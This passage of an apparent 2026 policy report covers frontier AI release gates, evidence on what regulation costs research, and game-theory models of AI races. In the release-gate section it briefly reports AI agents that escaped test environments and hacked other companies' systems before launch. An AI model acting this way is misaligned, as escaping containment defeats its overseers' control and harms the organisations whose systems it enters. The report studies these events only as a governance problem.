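| Amodei's proposal | Computing power | An agency or authorised private testers | The government, on four grounds |

Limits on release also put American companies at a disadvantage in competition with China, though how much is disputed. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell their own models abroad. Foreign customers can plan fairly easily for a known wait of 30 days, but a sudden withdrawal of unknown length is worse for them because they can't be sure an American model will still work next week. The damage from June may therefore have come more from the surprise than from the caution.

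### Models that never reach the gate

A release gate doesn't restrict how a developer uses a model before releasing it. Companies first use their best models internally, to write code and do research, and the June order doesn't limit that. The agents that got out of test environments in 2026 did their hacking before any public launch. Amodei's plan would test whether a model can automate AI research, which is mostly a danger inside the company, but the power he describes is to block deployment. A strict gate could make matters slightly worse if it leads companies to delay release and outsiders learn about a model later. The accord's controls on training are better suited to this problem, but the companies apply them to themselves.

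The EU has a similar gap because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over the escaped agents. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could reply that it doesn't apply to an agent inside another company's systems. However, the drafters were probably thinking of planned trials rather than escapes.

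Open-weight models pose a different problem. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because the model ran on computers that it or its partners controlled. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses this control once it publishes a model's weights. A mistaken decision to allow release therefore can't be reversed. Foreign developers might not take part in pre-release testing at all. A Chinese company that publishes weights from China has little reason to give the NSA early access, and Americans can still download the model.

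Even when a model is tested before release, the testers usually depend on the company they are judging. After the June withdrawal, Anthropic promised government evaluators earlier access, help from its technical staff and a significant amount of computing power. This support improves the tests, but it is voluntary, so a company can refuse to show its next model to testers who publish an embarrassing report. The Commission can demand access by law, though it still needs people who know what to look for.

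Britain's institute may now depend on both developers and Washington for access to models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, observes that the American framework lets Washington see each covered model before any other trusted partner does. If the unpublished rules also restrict sharing with foreign governments, a developer willing to let the institute test its model might still have to ask Washington first.

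## What caution costs research and industry

When a developer waits 30 days for a government test, the delay is easy to measure, but most losses from caution are harder to see. A virologist drops an idea before applying for funding, a start-up hires a lawyer instead of an engineer, or a company opens its next laboratory in another country. Economists have measured some of these losses, mostly after rules unrelated to dangerous viruses or frontier AI. Their estimates range from no clear effect to the loss of more than half of a field's output, partly because they measured different things over very different periods.

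### Where the losses come from

The most direct loss is a project that nobody does because the government has banned it or stopped funding it. A delay usually does less harm, since the work still gets done, but for the first year or two a delayed project and a cancelled one look the same in the data. Compliance takes money that companies could have spent on research, and the burden is heaviest for small companies. People and firms can also move abroad, in which case the work continues but their country loses it.

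Some people also abandon permitted work because they can't tell what the rules allow. Even a very cautious government has no reason to want this.

These losses overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. A company that moves a project abroad to avoid the cost of a certificate could appear under departures, projects lost at home and compliance costs.

### American stem cells after 2001

Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, and scientists obtained them by destroying embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing lines of these cells but not on new ones. Private donors, companies and state governments could still fund research on new lines.

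*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured what happened to stem cell research after Bush's policy. It counted the American and foreign papers that cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells, as a sign of how much work built on those discoveries. It then did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. That field had also taken off in 1998 with American pioneers, but Bush's policy did not restrict it. A change that affected all of American biology, such as the growth of science in Asia, should appear in both fields, so the difference between them is a reasonable estimate of what happened to stem cells in particular.

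By this measure, American follow-up work fell short by 51% in 2001, 59% in 2002 and 2003, and 29% from 2004 to 2007. The gap for 2007 alone was too small to distinguish from chance.

The 2001 figure is too large for the policy alone to explain. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to be published, so a decision in August could hardly have halved output for the whole year. NIH had invited proposals in 2000, but the new administration put the money on hold while it reviewed the question. American laboratories probably lost work to this delay as well as to the policy itself.

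The top 25 American universities lost ground in 2002 and 2003 but then recovered almost fully, while other American institutions recovered only partly. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006, though it had to keep the work physically separate from anything federally funded. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped only in 2001. State governments had little to do with the rebound, because it began before the first state grants arrived in December 2005.

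That recovery was reassuring for anyone who wanted American science to stay strong. It would be less reassuring to a government that restricts research to stop dangerous experiments, because the policy held back the poorer universities for only a few years and the best-equipped laboratories for about two.

The result doesn't depend entirely on the comparison with RNA interference. Furman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the stem cell papers with unrelated papers from the same journals. When they used research on adult and animal stem cells instead, only the fall in 2002 and 2003 stood out. That comparison is weaker, because scientists who lost funding for human embryonic cells could easily move to the other kinds.

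### Turning lost papers into months

A minister who wants to know how far behind the country is can convert these percentage falls into months of lost work. If American laboratories would otherwise have published 100 of these papers every year from 2001 to 2007, then by the measured percentages they lost 51 papers in 2001, 59 in each of 2002 and 2003, and 29 in each of the next four years. That is 285 papers out of 700, or 2.85 years of work at 100 papers a year, so the field was about 34 months behind at the end of 2007.

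However, a young field usually grows. If the expected output had started at 100 papers and risen by 25% a year, the total over seven years would have been about 1,507, and the actual total about 964. Without the restriction, the laboratories would have reached 964 papers in mid-2006. The delay shrinks to about 18 months, because a growing field makes up its early losses faster.

The world as a whole lost a smaller share of its output than the United States did. American and foreign laboratories produced similar numbers of these papers before 2001, so in the steady case the world lost 285 papers out of 1,400, or about 17 months of output. That assumes foreign laboratories neither sped up nor slowed down.

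All three answers depend on every paper being equally useful and the percentages being exact, which they aren't. They also depend on the whole gap being an American loss. But the percentages compare American output with foreign output, so part of the gap could come from foreign laboratories that moved faster once their competitors lost funding.

### Companies near a threshold

French companies face much heavier labour rules once they reach 50 employees. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, compared companies of different sizes and found that those just below the threshold were less likely to innovate. These companies also responded less when demand for their products rose, presumably because growth would have taken them over the threshold.

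In the working-paper version, Aghion and colleagues use a model to estimate that the rules lower innovation across the whole economy by about 5.4%, which does as much harm as a 2.2% cut in consumption. Unlike the stem cell shortfall, this loss lasts as long as the rules do. But it affects only small improvements to existing technology. In a research brief, they explain that a company that innovates despite the rules will aim for something big enough to take it well past 50 employees.

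These percentages come from labour rules, so they are weak evidence about safety policy, but the same mechanism could apply to any rule with a threshold. California's law on frontier models gives a developer with just under $500 million in revenue some reason to stay below that figure, though few companies would turn down much business to avoid publishing a safety plan.

### Apps after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law, took effect in May 2018. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%. Because it is hard to predict which apps will succeed, some of the missing ones would have become popular. Janßen and colleagues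 estimate that consumers' benefit from apps would fall by 32% in the long run.

Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had been removing old and low-quality apps from its store at the time. Nearly 117,000 disappeared in a single day, more than a month before the law took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its total.

This criticism badly weakens the claim about apps that disappeared. It does less damage to the claim about new apps, because Janßen and colleagues also found that the number of new apps fell by half in Apple's store, which Google's clear-out can't explain. Still, both figures only compare the years before the law with the years after it. The GDPR covers anyone who handles the data of EU residents, wherever they are based, so there was no group of unaffected apps to compare with. The number of new apps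 also began to fall before May 2018, and this may be because developers were anticipating the law or because the market was filling up.

A survey of 650 German app developers by Janßen and colleagues found more modest effects. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had built an app and decided not to launch it. One developer deleted several small apps because the legal situation was unclear. The survey reached only developers still in business, so it may miss the worst cases.

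None of this includes the benefits of privacy. Apps became less intrusive after the GDPR, although this partly continued an earlier trend.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from April 1, 2023 until late April. People still quote a result from that month, that the output of Italian programmers fell by half. It comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which compared users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France.

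The 50% drop was only in releases of finished versions of programs, and only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. On a typical day, 2.4% of these users released something. That share fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days of the block, and then the effect disappeared. Other measures of output didn't change significantly.

A year later the same two economists replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It covered 36,000 programmers over four working days on either side of the block and added Spain to the comparison. They found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced programmers became slightly more productive without ChatGPT, perhaps because they had been losing time to its mistakes, while more experienced ones closed fewer bug reports and other tasks.

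Investors took the block more seriously. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that during the block, shares in the Italian companies most exposed to the technology did about 9% worse than shares in less exposed ones. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, and in early April nobody knew how long the block would last. Some evidence suggests the block also affected actual office work. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by the same economists, reports that Italian financial analysts issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same company.

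Programmers could easily cope with the Italian block. They could use a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, or switch to a rival chatbot or GitHub's coding assistant. ChatGPT was also only four months old. A country that cut its programmers off from AI tools in 2026 would probably lose much more.

### Estimates for the EU AI Act

Most estimates of the AI Act's cost come from organizations with a stake in the answer. The academic paper *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats two older figures. One, an increase of up to 17% in development costs, comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission, three years before the law was final. *Making digital regulation work* presents a study by the German AI Association, which represents AI companies, and the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm. The Parliament Magazine article *€31bn cost on Europe's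 Innovators*, which argues against the act, quotes that study's results. The App Association, a trade group, commissioned a survey of more than 1,000 small technology companies in Europe and the United States. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, paid for Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, which the German AI Association also supported.

| Source of the estimate | Who paid for or produced it | Estimate |
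|---|---|---|
| Older figures in *Red Teaming AI Policy* | European Commission, for the 17% | Up to €400,000 per system; up to 17% on development costs |
| Study quoted in The Parliament Magazine | German AI Association and General Catalyst Institute | €300,000 a year, mostly for certification |
| The App Association | The association itself | $109,000 to $375,000 a year per small company, from delays |
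| Hacker and colleagues | Bertelsmann Stiftung | No figure; longer development and avoided products |

The App Association overstates what companies lose when a new AI model reaches them late. It starts with a typical company's operating costs of $1.75 million, then allows for the companies that save nothing from AI, face no delay or find a way around it, which leaves about 18% of those costs. It counts that entire sum, $313,000 for a year's delay, as lost savings, but the companies that did save money with AI reported a typical saving of 8.9%. Applying that rate reduces the loss to about $28,000, and the total for a small company to between $38,000 and $90,000 a year.

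The survey's simpler questions are more useful. Among European and British developers, 58% said that regulation had delayed a launch, compared with 44% of American developers. The stricter European rules may account for that gap of about 14 percentage points, but the gap also reflects privacy and competition law, not just the AI Act. Some scholars think that clear and consistent rules help small companies (Jones, 2025, *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*).

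Hacker and colleagues interviewed 15 organisations and held a workshop, so they can describe problems but not measure them. Companies reported longer development, sceptical investors and products they had avoided because the act might class them as high-risk. They were reacting to duties that had not yet taken effect.

Claims that companies are leaving need similar care. According to ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts*, 24% of founders in one survey had moved their headquarters because of regulation or were considering it, so the figure doesn't show how many left. Commission researchers, also cited by ITPro, found that between 3.3% and 4.3% of start-ups with venture capital had moved their headquarters, ten times the rate for similar companies without it. Both groups face the same rules, which suggests that investors and access to capital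 matter more than regulation. Moving also does little to avoid the AI Act, because a company that sells to Europeans still has to follow it.

The European Commission has accepted part of the complaint. In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), it promised changes that could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The estimate covers digital rules in general, and the Commission was promoting its own proposal.

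### What companies might get in return

Clear rules can benefit the companies that must follow them. Some of the companies that Hacker and colleagues interviewed preferred one European law to a different one in each country, and some hoped that compliance would give them an advantage over competitors. But interviewees also complained often about vague definitions and missing guidance, so the act has not yet given companies much certainty. American stem cell researchers faced similar uncertainty. President Obama lifted Bush's restrictions in 2009, but lawsuits and political disputes soon put federal funding in doubt again. *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research* (Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick, 2012) called for federal funding to be regular as well as larger.

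Public trust is harder to measure. The average app attracted more use after the GDPR, but Janßen and colleagues attribute this to higher costs, which left only apps with many expected users worth building. The increase may therefore not show that people trusted apps more.

None of these studies measures the reduction in accidents, which is the benefit that matters most to a cautious government. Economists can measure a drop in published papers within a year or two, but serious accidents are rare, and nobody can observe one that a rule prevented. The gene therapy industry's support for a moratorium on heritable editing suggests that companies think accidents are expensive. A comparison that includes only what economists have measured will nearly always favour fewer rules.

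### British embryo research

Britain is the usual example of strict rules alongside strong science. A 1990 law requires anyone doing research on human embryos to have a licence from a national regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, and makes it a crime to work without one. Nobody may keep an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. In 2016 the regulator allowed a team in London to edit the genes of embryos for research.

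English laboratories produced two of the 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells that Furman and colleagues used, and American laboratories produced five, though the United States had more than five times as many people as England. After 2001, Britain increased its support for the field, hoping to gain an advantage. Furman and colleagues list Britain among the countries with permissive policies, which is right in the sense that a British scientist with a licence could create new stem cell lines and get public money for it. An American scientist with private money needed no federal licence for the same work, but couldn't get federal funding for it.

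The British case shows that a country can require permission for every project and still do well, but not that the licences helped. Britain was already strong, having produced the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation in 1978, and nobody knows what its scientists would have done under looser rules. Two papers are also very little evidence for judging a country. Furman and colleagues didn't try to estimate the effect of any country's policy except that of the United States, because no other country had changed its rules as suddenly.

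The British case suggests that a strict rule needn't cause the kind of uncertainty that hurt American researchers in 2001. A British scientist could find out whether a project was legal by applying for a licence.

### One field or the whole country

A country can fall behind in one line of research without losing its position in science or industry. Human embryonic stem cells were a small part of American medical research. Even in 2008, NIH spent $88 million on them, compared with $938 million on all stem cell research and $5.5 billion on cancer. Scientists who gave up on embryonic cells could work on adult or animal ones, and American research on RNA interference continued unaffected. Furman and colleagues were most surprised by how robust the American stem cell community was.

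The July ban on dangerous gain-of-function research probably resembles this case, since it does not affect most of biotechnology. A general slowdown in frontier AI would be different because governments expect the same models to improve software, weapons and scientific research. Falling behind in frontier AI could therefore weaken a country in several areas at once.

### Why frontier AI is a poor fit

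Janßen and colleagues studied millions of apps, and Kreitmeir and Raschky studied thousands of programmers, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. If one of them releases its next model late after a new law, the cause may be the law, a failed training run or a shortage of chips. There is also no obvious comparison group, because the leading companies all sell in the same markets and a law such as the AI Act covers all of them.

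Compliance also takes a larger share of revenue from a company that small. The German AI Association expects compliance to cost €300,000 a year, which would be about 16% of the revenue of a typical company in the App Association's survey. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the level at which California's strictest duties begin, the same amount would be less than 0.1%. A frontier developer faces more demanding rules and would spend more, though probably still a small share of its budget.

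American stem cell research needed about six years to recover from its delay, which was tolerable in a field where treatments take decades to develop. ChatGPT has been available to the public for less than six years, and a country that took that long to catch up in AI would find the technology completely changed. Even a month's delay loses a developer money if customers move to a rival's newer model, so the damage from a delay depends heavily on whether the rival has to wait too.

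## How competition lowers safety

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that developers that fear losing customers to a faster rival have a reason to invest too little in safety. But knowing this isn't enough to predict how much safety a competitor will give up, or when it would prefer to hold back.

Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, to try to work out how competition affects safety. Their models are useful for examining assumptions, not for forecasting. Anyone who claims that a country must not slow down is assuming something about its lead, the prize for winning and the danger, and a model makes those assumptions explicit.

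### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016) presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

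A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds another team winning. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The lead and the safety level are in the same unit because a team's score is its capability minus its safety level. If full precautions (a safety level of 1) would delay a team by ten months, then D = 0.2 is a lead of two months.

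When the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up has two options:

- It can overtake, but only by dropping its own safety just below s − D. It then wins, and its expected payoff is just under s − D.
- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth 1 − e to the runner-up, so its expected payoff is s(1 − e).

Overtaking pays if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader therefore keeps its position as long as its safety is no higher than D/e. That is the most it can afford, up to the maximum of 1:

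s = D/e, capped at 1

If the leader's advantage is D = 0.2 and the runner-up values the leader's success at 1 − e, with e = 0.5, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it is s = 0.4. That leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader took full precautions (s = 1), the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.8, and would prefer that to the 0.5 it gets from the leader's success. At s = 0.4, the runner-up would have to drop to 0.2 to win, and it already gets 0.2 by letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5), so it has no reason to try. With e = 0.2, both options are worth 0.8 to the runner-up even when the leader takes full precautions, so the runner-up gains nothing by cutting safety to win.

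The runner-up never wins in this example, but the threat alone makes the leader give up most of its safety. The formula also implies that halving the enmity does as much good as doubling the lead.

If the teams are exactly level, D is 0 and they take no precautions at all, however mild their rivalry, because the slightest edge decides the race. This result is hard to believe. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that the weaker side sometimes wins. Without luck, its formula is the same, D/e. When luck matters a lot, both sides stay careful, because skipping a precaution hardly changes who wins.

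### Knowing how far the rival has got

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information can make a race more dangerous. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and µ, so a high µ means skill matters more than risk-taking. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give a 0% chance of disaster with no information, 33% with private information and 42% with full information.

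In a race between two teams, a team that knows neither side's capability can't tell whether it needs to take risks with safety, and taking them might spoil a win it would have had anyway. A team that knows only its own capability will cut corners on safety if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both teams know each other's capabilities, the danger arises whenever the two are close, which happens more often than both being weak.

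But the ranking depends on the inputs. At e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the same formulas give 50%, 78% and 67%, so full information is safer than private information. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that full information is more dangerous than private information only when small advantages are likely to decide the race.

Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes it harder for both firms to keep holding back. In the older model, the teams choose once and can't respond, so there is no agreement for secrecy to undermine. AI development goes on for years, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic on this point, and the older finding is a weak argument for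 hiding progress from rivals.

### Race or pause

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks) or pause. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

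The model has five inputs:

- D, the capability gap, is how far the frontrunner is ahead. (The paper writes it as Δ.)
- W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 to a state, and a safe win by its rival is worth 1 − W.
- C is the cost of losing control of the AI. A catastrophe is worth −C to both states, and C can be greater than 1.
- σ (sigma) is technical uncertainty. When it is low, the more capable state nearly always wins.
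- s is safety, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. A state that races and wins therefore has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, 38% to 51% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. "Pause" is slightly misleading, because in the model a state that pauses can still win. The comparison is between a fast, risky race and a slower, perfectly safe one.

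If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−D/σ)), where exp is the exponential function. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp((1 − s)/σ). Its expected payoff is then:

(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (chance of losing) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here r is the rival's safety level. Each state picks whichever option pays better given what the other does, which leads to one of four outcomes:

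| Outcome | Name in the paper | Why it is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | Safe Harmony | The catastrophe is too costly for either to risk |
| Trust problem | Trust | Each pauses if the other does, and races if the other does |
| Laggard races | Subversion | The frontrunner prefers safety; the laggard sees a chance to overtake |
| Both race | Preemption | Each fears losing more than it fears catastrophe |

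### Two equal states

Take two equally capable states (D = 0) in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with little luck (σ = 0.1). If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its odds improve by a factor of exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which gives it an 82% chance. These are a state's expected payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.5 | 0.1824 − 0.1226C |
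| It races | 0.6949 − 0.1226C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If its rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when C is above about 1.6. If its rival races, it does better by pausing only when C is above about 8.9. Both states therefore race when C is below about 1.6 and pause when it is above about 8.9. Between these values, each state does better by pausing only if the other also pauses, so each needs to trust that the other will.

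That middle range is wide because the effect of a pause depends on what the rival does. Pausing instead of racing cuts the chance of catastrophe from 12% to zero if the rival also pauses, but only from 15% to 12% if the rival races, because the reckless rival will then probably win. The pausing state also gives up most of its own chance of winning. This is the strongest mathematical support for the view that holding back alone achieves little, at least between equally matched states.

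If the frontrunner has a lead of 0.2 and everything else is unchanged, it wins 88% of the time when both make the same choice. If the laggard pauses, the frontrunner does too, because racing would raise its chance of winning only to 97% and add a substantial risk of catastrophe. If the laggard races, the frontrunner still pauses when C is above about 1.4. With this lead, its pause cuts the risk from 15% to 6%, because it will probably win anyway.

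The laggard is harder to persuade to pause. Racing against a frontrunner that pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%, so it races unless C is above about 3.6. Both states therefore race when C is below 1.4, and both pause when it is above about 3.6. The frontrunner's lead removes the trust problem, but between those two values the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races.

It is less clear whether a state that is very far behind would gamble. In this model it would, because racing has no downside for it unless it wins. But *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races between states, finds that a weak state that is behind leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of Argentina and Brazil, which could have built nuclear weapons but did not join a race they had little hope of winning.

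### What moves states from one outcome to another

The formulas in the appendix to Roussel and colleagues show how the boundaries move for two equal states when one input changes:

| | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Case above | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage falls to 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Technical uncertainty rises to 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Risk from racing falls to 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |

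Both states are more willing to pause when the prize is smaller. More uncertainty has the same effect, because racing then improves a state's chances by less. The last row shows that, surprisingly, a lower risk makes it easier for a state to pause while its rival races. This happens because one number sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained from it, so lowering the risk also lowers the speed gained. In reality, a state might gain speed without much extra risk, or take a large risk for very little speed.

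States act on the cost they perceive. Roussel and colleagues cite expert letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes to argue that the perceived cost has been rising, which would move states towards a pause. But most of that evidence concerns researchers and the public, and a president who dismisses the warnings will act as if the cost were close to zero.

Simpler models give a similar pattern. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two equal countries. Each races if the extra chance of coming first, multiplied by the extra value of coming first, is greater than the shared harm from a dangerous AI. Otherwise, the problem is whether they can trust each other to hold back. In a version with many rounds, cooperation is easier if the decisive breakthrough is unlikely to come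 soon and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh find that their two firms race when the danger is low, may race or hold back when it is moderate, and hold back when it is high.

### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. About 340 people, playing in pairs, chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate payoff but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

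Players facing a maximum risk of 90% took the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%, although the two researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either, but they were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had just done so.

That fits the trust problem well, but it came from an analysis the researchers had not planned. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind took more risks, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a mistake would harm everyone.

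### What the models leave out

Both main models treat each competitor as a single decision-maker, but in the United States, private companies build frontier AI and compete with each other as well as with China. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though the danger means they would expect winning to leave them worse off.

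*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates that three racing companies would take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that beats top experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4%. If only one company slowed down, its rivals would slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit would be lost.

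These figures depend heavily on the inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The general point, which is more reliable than the numbers, is that a government can impose one speed limit on all its own companies, while neither state in the Roussel model can impose one on the other. Gan also finds that the White House accord of September 2026 wouldn't slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

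Adding competitors also raises the risk when the competitors are states. In the example with e = 1 and µ = 2, increasing the number of fully informed teams from two to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding states to their own model would also make a pause harder.

States also misjudge their rivals. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because Soviet leaders boasted about their production. The United States responded by building missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. In the first model, if a leader with D = 0.2 and e = 0.5 believes its lead is only 0.1, it cuts its safety from 0.4 to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%, although its rival has done nothing. This is one reason the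 disputed estimates of the American lead in AI matter.

The payoffs are even harder to estimate, because nobody can measure W or C. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner's advantage would be as large as supporters of racing assume. A rapid series of AI improvements could give one country a huge lead, but it would also make that country more likely to lose control of its AI, and with it the advantage. If they are right, a large W tends to come with a higher risk of catastrophe, whereas in both models the two can vary independently. The second country might also win the prize if it can copy the first one's work cheaply.

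### When being first brings little

A state gains little from being first to make a virus more transmissible, so W is low in the Roussel model. With W = 0.1 and the other values unchanged from the case of two equal states, each state does better by pausing, whatever its rival does, even if C is zero. The usual argument against pausing, that a rival will go ahead anyway, is therefore much weaker for these experiments than for frontier AI.

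Scientists can gain a lot from publishing first even if their country gains nothing, so laboratories may race when their governments have no reason to. A government that suspects a secret weapons programme may also think it has more to gain from winning the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that biologists in the Soviet weapons programme put performance ahead of safety partly because they feared the Americans would catch up.

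The loser of a research race can also cause harm, because any laboratory that handles a dangerous pathogen can have an accident. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions also affect the risk in their model, both sides took fewer, because each bore the full burden of its own precautions but received only part of the benefit.

At least one input is easier to estimate for biology than for AI. One study found about one accidental infection for every 100 person-years of full-time work in American high-containment laboratories. Most such infections don't start an outbreak, so the chance of a disaster is lower. But the infection rate comes from actual accidents, while the 15% for superintelligence comes from asking researchers what they expect.

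## The arguments for and against holding back alone

In September 2026, American politicians, AI companies and scholars disagreed about how much winning is worth, how dangerous AI is and what China will do, which are the main inputs to the race models. They argued mostly without numbers. Much of the argument was about holding back alone.

### A rival that will not stop

The most common argument against the United States slowing down AI alone is that China will keep going whatever the United States does, that the country that gets far ahead will have power the other can't offset, and that China would use that power against American interests.

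Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). On September 8 he warned that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter", including the American defence budget (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium for the same reason and feared that hurried regulation by Congress would make the United States lose the race (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). President Trump added that winning would help address the risks (Associated Press). In May he had called off the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the ceremony because he worried it might reduce America's advantage (Fortune, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026).

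According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the belief that the first country to build very powerful AI would gain lasting dominance became popular in Washington after ChatGPT's release. Some people who stress AI's effect on national power oppose even mutual restraint, including Dodge and Hochberg (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*.

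The best reply is that a rival's choice isn't fixed. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if one country races to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent people at every cognitive task, the other has more reason to believe that it must race too. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they consider that scenario unrealistic. In 2025 they saw signs that no such race had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, staff still moved between laboratories and countries, and many frontier models had public weights.

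A year later, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still found in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China wasn't obviously trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. Washington had also allowed some sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China, which doesn't look like an all-out race. According to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Chinese policymakers have reasons to focus on a self-reliant chip industry and lower costs.

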